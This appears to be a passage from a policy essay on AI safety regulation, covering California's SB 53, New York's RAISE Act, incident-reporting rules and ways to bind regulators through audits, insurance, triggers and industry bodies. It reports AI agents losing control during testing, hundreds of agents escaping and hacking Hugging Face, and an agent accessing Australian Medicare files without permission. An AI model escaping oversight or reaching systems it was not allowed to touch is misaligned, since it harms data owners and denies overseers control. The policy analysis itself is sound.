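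However, the hack was already famous. Hugging Face had disclosed it, OpenAI had called it a "warning shot", and officials would have had to explain doing nothing. The lawsuit therefore supports the claim that visibility puts pressure on enforcers, but the visible event was an accident, and a missing safety assessment attracts much less attention.

The older laws may also be a poor substitute for a specific one. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties under the older laws would total $400,000, while 80 violations of SB 53 at $1 million each would total $80 million. Courts can also count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than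 the money.

### Do developers disclose what they should?

Two studies from 2025 show how much developers disclosed before SB 53 took effect. On that year's Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies scored an average of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, although some of the criteria had changed. The other study graded developers' safety plans item by item, and their overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practice from every plan would have scored 52%. Most plans did not set a numerical limit on risk or specify what would make the company pause development.

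A company with a low score would not necessarily have broken SB 53. The law requires a company's framework to cover certain subjects but doesn't set a minimum quality, so a thin answer may be enough.

The evidence from 2026 is mostly individual cases. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged in September that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including on the danger of losing control of its latest models. The claim remains unproven, but it shows how a disclosure law can help outsiders. Although the Midas Project has no power to demand documents, it could compare OpenAI's promises with its website and notice a gap.

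OpenAI and other companies have often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times. On 16 September OpenAI published a new policy of leaning towards disclosure even when it was unsure how much an incident mattered.

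Bonta's experience suggests that the state struggles to get information too. He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If he is even partly right, a confidential reporting system that relies on developers to judge what to report will miss a lot.

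### The Medicare files

A reporting duty would have to catch incidents like the one in June 2026 when, according to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint, OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites. An agent gained access to files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI was late in telling the Australian government.

California's SB 53 would probably not have required a report. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its own developer can also count. Reading health records without permission is a serious breach of privacy, but it does not kill or physically injure anyone.

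Even if the law covered the incident, the 15 days would start only when OpenAI discovered it, so a company that monitored its agents badly could take months to report and still be on time. New York's 72-hour deadline has the same weakness, although it can also start when a company knows enough to suspect an incident. The report would go to officials in California or New York, who have no duty to tell Australia.

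The first version of the RAISE Act might have done better. It counted a model acting without a user's request as a safety incident if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An agent that accesses a foreign government's files without being asked arguably meets that definition. OpenAI would still have had to notice the incident, and its report would have gone to New York officials.

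The Australian incident came before the attack on Hugging Face, so a prompt report in June might have led a regulator to ask, a few weeks before hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped, how the company contained them. That is a reason to make developers report near misses as well as injuries, much as airlines do.

A better rule could require a developer to report whenever its models access an outside computer system without the owner's permission, and to tell the owner within a few days. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, because the owner often has its own records of who connected to its system. The regulator could use these records as the IRS uses employers' wage reports. New York's portal could provide a modest version of this check if victims use it, because a victim's report with no matching developer report would strongly suggest concealment.

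Such a rule would produce many trivial reports, and officials would need a way to sort them, since one company had more than 80 losses of control. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others lists how to do this among the choices California still has to make. The rule would also miss dangers that never leave the developer's own computers.

### Why lawmakers settled for disclosure

Lawmakers in both California and New York passed bills that limited risk, but the laws that resulted are about disclosure. This looks like a trade, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes it as one, in which California gave up provisions on safety and liability after the technology industry lobbied against them. *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) says Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because of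 the industry's objections.

Newsom also wrote in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. This was a reasonable criticism of the compute threshold, but he later signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold.

Experts most often give scientific uncertainty as the reason. In the California expert report that Newsom commissioned, Bommasani and colleagues cite "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation" and recommend policies that generate evidence. They also argue that transparency can improve accountability, competition and public trust, because the industry shows "systemic opacity in key areas". The report did not endorse any bill. But Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, rewrote SB 53 as a transparency law three weeks after its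 release, and his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* says the new provisions drew on the report's recommendations.

Others who favour the law reason similarly. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* presents disclosure as an alternative to controlling or restricting what models can do, and as a way to build the information that later AI policy will need. Anthropic backed the bill partly because it required disclosure instead of prescribing technical measures, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. As a developer, Anthropic has an obvious interest in preferring disclosure, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

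None of these people say they chose disclosure because they doubted the regulator would enforce anything stronger. Brookings mentions commitment, but it means turning companies' voluntary promises into duties the public can check. Lawmakers might not admit to distrusting their own officials, so their silence proves little, and the design of the laws is better evidence.

A legislature worried about a lenient regulator would want outsiders to be able to watch the regulator. It might require incident reports to be published after a delay, make officials explain why they closed a case, or let private citizens sue when the state did nothing. SB 53 does none of this. It keeps incident reports secret, lets the attorney general decide whether to sue, and gives citizens no right to sue in his place. Lawmakers designed it almost entirely to show outsiders what developers do, rather than what the regulator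 does, so the regulator's inability to commit is unlikely to have been their motive.

Scientific uncertainty alone doesn't explain the result either. California dropped the annual outside audit that was in SB 1047, but requiring an audit doesn't take better tests, and Illinois now requires one. Uncertainty also doesn't explain New York's 90% cut to its penalty for failing to report an incident. Industry opposition fits both changes better. The scientific explanation would be more convincing if California had dropped only the limit on unreasonable risk, which nobody knows how to measure.

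The states also copied each other, so three similar laws are weaker evidence of considered judgment than they appear to be. Ziosi et al. say that SB 53 inspired the laws in New York and Illinois, and CSIS finds bills built on the same idea in Michigan and Massachusetts. Federal hostility to state regulation may have encouraged the copying, because a state that adopts a familiar, modest law is less exposed to federal opposition than one that tries something new.

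The theory of observable standards could still be right about the effect of these laws, whatever legislators intended. But the theorem on monetary policy is about whether people can see what the central bank did. A law that lets outsiders see what the developer does, but not what the regulator does, has only part of the advantage of observability.

### The case against disclosure alone

Critics mainly complain that SB 53 reveals what companies intend but does not establish what they do. Stanford Law School's analysis argues that catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities, verified compliance and institutions to check both, and that the law offers only "disclosure of intentions". The expert report supports the critics here more than the law's defenders tend to admit, since Bommasani and colleagues wanted "robust mechanisms to independently verify safety claims", along with protection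 for whistleblowers and outside evaluators. Ziosi and colleagues maintain that SB 53 does empower government bodies to verify companies' claims, but they also say that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Without audits, such a law depends heavily on whistleblowers, who are among the few people who can reveal that a company is ignoring its framework. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. An engineer unsure whether they're protected has a strong reason to keep quiet, and the attorney general may then never learn of a possible violation.

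Rost borrows a definition of accountability with three conditions: others can observe what somebody does, a competent body can make them justify it, and that body can impose consequences. SB 53 makes some progress on observation, but it has no routine procedure in which a developer must defend its framework before experts, and the consequences are small. New York's plan for DIGIT and the Binghamton centre to review frameworks could meet the second condition if the reviewers ask difficult questions and the state publishes the answers.

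Other critics think that even these laws require too much. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes concerns that the requirements could burden developers and slow innovation. The required documents probably add little burden, since large developers already publish most of them, but overlapping deadlines and definitions in several states do add work. Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too early to judge SB 53, which had been in force for a month.

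AEI defends transparency as the right starting point, which is a weaker claim than saying that transparency is enough. According to ARI, Newsom himself said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". The strongest evidence for the critics is that the most alarming AI incident of the law's first year did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Neither a higher penalty nor a stricter duty to publish frameworks would have changed that. An outside auditor with access to OpenAI's records might have found the earlier escapes, but only if the audit covered internal testing as well as finished models. Wiener expects that California could bring back compulsory audits under its next governor, and some members of Congress have proposed a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

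## Ways to make a regulator keep its word

A legislature may gain more by imposing duties on the regulator than by adding duties for developers, which is mainly what critics of the state laws want. In the earlier comparison of a risk limit with a fixed test, the test did better only because the regulator could not promise to inspect. The case for a cruder standard therefore weakens as a government becomes better able to bind its regulator.

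### Contracts and independent agencies

Governments that sell their telephone networks have a similar problem. A company cannot take buried cables elsewhere, so once it has paid for them, the government can win votes by forcing its prices down until they barely cover its running costs. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that many kinds of regulatory procedure worked as long as something restrained officials from acting arbitrarily. Without that restraint, companies did not make long-term investments. Restraining officials sometimes required inflexible rules.

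Spiller's *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization* (1992) describes three privatizations. Chile passed a detailed electricity law and ran its state-owned companies under it before selling them, so investors could see the rules working. Argentina sold its telephone network while leaving officials wide discretion, and only three outside investors wanted it. Jamaica wrote its rules into the telephone company's licence. The government could not change the licence on its own, and courts would uphold it as a contract. But the licence guaranteed such a high return for so long that Spiller thought a later government might want to renegotiate it.

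These contracts work because the company loses money if the government breaks its word, so it goes to court. An AI developer gains when its regulator waives a safety standard, so it won't sue. A licence would therefore protect a developer from harsh treatment but wouldn't stop the regulator from being lenient. It could still help with the ratchet effect, for example by guaranteeing that a developer's standard won't rise for three years if the developer does better than the law requires.

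A more common device is an agency whose heads politicians cannot easily dismiss. Europe had few such agencies in the early 1980s, but they had spread across countries and industries by the end of the century (Gilardi 2005, *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*). In Kleit's model, carmakers gambled that a strong president would overrule the agency, and that gamble is less likely to succeed when the agency is independent. But independence does not remove the agency's own temptation to break its word. An independent levee agency that cared about the people on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain would still build the levees.

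It has also become harder to make a regulator independent in the United States. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress could not restrict the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. President Trump had told two of them that their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities". According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), Congress can now protect officials from dismissal only at agencies that exercise no executive power. A federal AI regulator that could impose penalties would almost certainly not qualify. The ruling does not stop states from protecting their own regulators.

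### Automatic triggers

A legislature can also write into law what the regulator must do and when. In 1991 GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported on 72 cases in which bank regulators had found problems. It judged that the regulators should have taken stronger action in 37 of them, and it blamed their wide discretion and cooperative philosophy. It also found that banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers. It recommended a "tripwire system" that would require forceful action against specific unsafe practices.

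That year Congress passed a law requiring regulators to act promptly when a bank was short of capital. If a bank's failure cost the deposit insurance fund more than $25 million or 2% of the bank's assets, whichever was greater, an inspector general had to report on how the regulator had supervised it.

The results were disappointing. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reported more than 300 bank failures since 2007, which cost the fund almost $60 billion, and called for changes to the system. The triggers may still have helped, since nobody knows how large the losses would have been without them.

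One likely reason for the losses is that capital is a late warning, as GAO had pointed out in 1991. Suppose a bank has capital of 60 and the law requires the regulator to act when the bank reports less than 40. Its loans lose 10 every quarter, and the bank takes three quarters to report each loss. At the end of the sixth quarter, it reports capital of 30 and the regulator has to act, but by then the bank has lost all 60.

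A regulator can also avoid applying a trigger by keeping it from being reached. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks reported more bad loans after federal examinations than after state ones. A lenient supervisor could therefore keep a weak bank above the threshold for longer by not challenging its accounts.

A trigger for AI based on injuries to people would come even later. GAO's original idea of tying action to unsafe practices seems better. For example, a law could require the regulator to open a public inquiry whenever a developer releases a model before finishing the tests it promised in its own framework. The required action should be mild at first, because a regulator has less reason to call off an inquiry than to waive a ruinous penalty.

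### Published reasons and the right to sue

A regulator can keep some freedom to depart from a rule if it has to explain large departures. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2004) suggest this for a central bank that has no private information about the economy. The bank would follow a simple rule and could depart from it by more than a set amount only if it gave its reasons.

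Publication lets every developer see a waiver, which strongly deterred waivers in the earlier example with five developers. But an official can still quietly close a file without publishing anything. A legislature could deal with this by requiring the regulator to publish a decision on every incident report within, say, 90 days, even when it decides to do nothing. This would take staff time, and the regulator would have to leave out details that could help an attacker. Publication may also fail to deter officials who are happy to defend a waiver, as American bank regulators were when they lowered the leverage ratio in 2025.

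The AI licence has nobody who loses from a waiver and can go to court, but giving other people the right to enforce the rule would change that. In the inspection game, a developer complies when the chance of a penalty is above 20%. If the regulator penalises only 10% of violations, outsiders would have to win cases over about one in nine of the rest to reach 20%.

Outsiders would need evidence to sue, so the right to sue is much more useful when the regulator has to publish its decisions. Rival developers would be the best informed, but they might sue just to delay a competitor. A narrower right might let outsiders sue only the regulator, to make it reach a decision, which would leave the technical judgment to experts. The telephone cases show that courts can hold a government to a promise when a company with money at stake sues, but they do not show that members of the public would be as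 effective.

### Handing enforcement to somebody else

A government that does not trust itself to enforce a rule can hire someone else to do it. In Melumad and Mookherjee's model, the government can make binding promises only about totals, because the public cannot verify how it divides its audits among taxpayers. If the government controls the audits itself, these promises achieve less than full commitment would. If it instead hires a manager and bases the manager's pay on those totals, it does as well as it would with full commitment.

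The inspection game suggests why paying a private firm to audit can help. The regulator in the game has no reason to inspect honest developers, but a firm that spends 2 on each audit and receives 3, whatever it finds, profits from auditing them. If the government cancelled the programme, the firm could sue for its fees. However, the firm would earn more by doing each audit badly, which is why the Gujarat experiment combined flat fees with random rechecks.

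The government could instead make the auditor's licence valuable. *Restricted competition as a reward for public service. The case of auditors* (1989) describes a tax system that keeps taxpayers honest with few audits, by letting auditors earn unusually high profits and threatening to revoke the licences of those that help people cheat. Suppose a licence brings in an extra $1 million a year and the auditor values each year's profit 20% less than the previous year's. Its future profits are worth $4 million. If it has a one-in-five chance of being caught, it expects to lose $800,000 by helping a developer cheat, so a favour worth more than that will tempt it. A leading AI developer could easily afford such a favour, so licences to audit these companies would have to be extremely valuable, or the chance of detection very high.

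An insurer has a different motive, because it pays for the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists ways insurers can reduce that harm, such as charging risky customers more, monitoring them and refusing to cover those that ignore safety requirements. Insurance also makes customers less careful, since somebody else will pay, so it reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. Competing insurers may charge too little to win customers. Trout therefore recommends a single specialised insurer for the few leading developers, preferably one they own jointly, which would cover only catastrophic risks. The government would have to make this insurance compulsory and stop each developer from setting up its own insurer. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the research.

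Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, is more doubtful about insurance. All the private insurers of American nuclear plants together offer policies of only $500 million, half the damage at which California's law begins to count a risk as catastrophic. The government covers further losses. Cyber insurers took decades to make their customers safer, mainly by getting them to take basic precautions such as installing updates on time.

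Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, favour a market of licensed private regulators like the one Bova and colleagues modelled. They expect the private regulators to compete to invent better ways of checking AI systems. The market should work best where a government can count the results, such as how many fraudulent transactions a bank's software approves, but catastrophes that have never happened cannot be counted. Thomas points out that the government would have to run its own tests to know whether the private regulators' results were valid, which would duplicate their work. Neither Hadfield nor Clark, who works at Anthropic, claims that the approach suits every case.

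Thomas, a Harvard law student, prefers an industry body under government supervision. His model is FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Every firm must join and pay fees, and a government agency can overturn FINRA's decisions. An AI version might have a dozen members, each with a seat on the board beside independent directors. No developer wants its rivals to skip tests that it had to run, so members would have a reason to report each other. But they might also agree to run fewer tests. Thomas would let the supervising agency sue a developer if the industry body failed to act.

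| Who enforces the standard | Why they might keep doing it | What the government must still be willing to do |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor with a fee for each audit | Every audit earns money | Recheck the audits and act on bad results |
| Insurer | It pays for the harm | Keep uninsured developers off the market and refuse to bail anyone out |
| Licensed private regulator | It could lose its licence | Discover what the regulator missed and revoke the licence |
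| Industry body | Members want their rivals to obey | Step in when the members are all lenient |

None of these arrangements removes the commitment problem, but they can replace a difficult promise with an easier one. Revoking an audit firm's licence harms the public far less than withdrawing a model that millions of people use, provided that other firms can take over the work. The government can also easily check before release whether a developer has insurance. But if the insurer refuses to cover the country's leading developer, the government would face the same pressure to let the company carry on as it would with no insurance requirement.

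Researchers may eventually be able to estimate the value of a more credible promise from an AI regulator. Edoardo Di Porto and his co-authors did this for tax enforcement in Italy, using audit records to compare the existing system with one in which the tax authority could commit. An AI regulator would need several years of records first.

### How much freedom to leave the regulator

The more tightly a legislature binds a regulator, the less the regulator can use what it knows. Athey and colleagues studied this tradeoff for a central bank that privately learns something about the economy each period. Sometimes slightly higher inflation would be best, but nobody else can check, so the bank is tempted to claim this all the time. Its loss in each period is

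½[(U + x − π)² + (π − θ)²],

where π and x again stand for inflation and wage growth, and U measures how strongly the bank is tempted to surprise people. θ is the private information, which is the inflation rate that current conditions call for.

Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and U is 0.375. The paper's formulas then give these results:

| Rule | Average loss |
|---|---|
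| Inflation must always be zero | 0.237 |
| The bank chooses freely | 0.224 |
| The bank chooses freely up to a cap of 0.25 | 0.188 |
| Ideal policy, if everybody could see θ and the bank could commit | 0.154 |

The cap works because the bank is only tempted to set inflation too high. Below the cap, it is free to respond to what it knows. Athey and colleagues prove that, as long as θ has a suitably regular distribution, no scheme does better than a simple cap, including one that gives the bank more freedom this year in exchange for less next year. Punishing the bank later for high inflation would keep its claims honest, but it would also hurt everyone else.

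The best cap gets lower as the temptation grows:

| Temptation (U) | Best cap on inflation | How often the cap holds the bank back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None needed | Never |
| 0.12 | 0.40 | 20% of the time |
| 0.375 | 0.25 | 50% of the time |
| 1 or more | 0 | Always |

For a safety regulator tempted to be lenient, the equivalent of the cap would be a floor, though this is an inference from a model of inflation. The legislature would set a legal minimum, such as 30 days of outside testing before any release, and let the regulator demand more and choose the tests. The cap in the model can vary with public information, and so could the floor, much as an adaptive speed limit changes with what the regulator learns.

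Athey and colleagues also conclude that a policymaker with no special knowledge should have no discretion. Most new AI regulators have almost no such knowledge, so perhaps they should start with little discretion and gain more as they learn. The model assumes that the cap is enforceable and that the policymaker otherwise shares society's goals. A regulator that cared mainly about the industry would need a higher floor.

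A rigid floor will sometimes be wrong. In Halac and Yared's *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, if audits are cheap enough, the best rule lets the policymaker act freely up to a limit and go beyond it only after an audit has verified the reason. The escape clause in the 1970 car rules left that check to the EPA. A better version for AI would have an independent panel check the regulator's reasons before the regulator could approve a model below the floor.

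### The case for keeping options open

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, think it is too early for strict rules on AI, because nobody knows what advanced systems will be able to do, governments have a poor record of predicting technology, and rules are hard to change. They would rather governments spent heavily on expert staff, secure testing and access to information, which take years to build, so that they could regulate competently if the need became clear. They think the stakes are high enough to accept a 95% chance of wasting the money on any one measure. Spiller, who favoured binding rules, also conceded that such rules make it harder for a regulator to respond to new technology.

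The disagreement depends largely on what the government will do later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule fixed today has a 60% chance of suiting future models. It would be worth 10 a year if it suits them and do 5 a year of harm if it doesn't, so on average it is worth 4 a year. A well-designed rule written later would be worth the full 10, but only if the government adopts and enforces it. Waiting is better if the chance of that is above 40%.

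Winter and Bullock suggest that strict rules might become politically inevitable once serious dangers appear. California's lawsuit after the Hugging Face hack offers some support, since a dramatic event moved an official to act. But a danger that grows slowly may never produce such an event, and more businesses will depend on the models by the time it becomes serious. Developers who expect no rule for several years also have less reason to prepare for one.

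Building capacity would also help a regulator that cannot commit, by making its inspections cheaper. But a later government can cut an agency's budget. Thomas's industry body would avoid this by funding itself with member fees, as FINRA does with its $1.3 billion budget.

A legislature could set many of a regulator's duties without predicting the technology. It could decide now how soon developers must report incidents, who may examine their models and when the regulator must publish its decisions. Test questions and pass marks need frequent changes, which a process like FINRA's might allow. FINRA can make minor rule changes immediately, and the supervising agency then has 60 days to reverse them.

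The floor is the part most likely to become outdated. A law could let the regulator raise it but require a vote of the legislature to lower it, though the independent panel could still approve exceptions for individual models. That would make it harder for the regulator to give in to the temptation to be lenient. But a floor set too high by mistake could stay in force for years.
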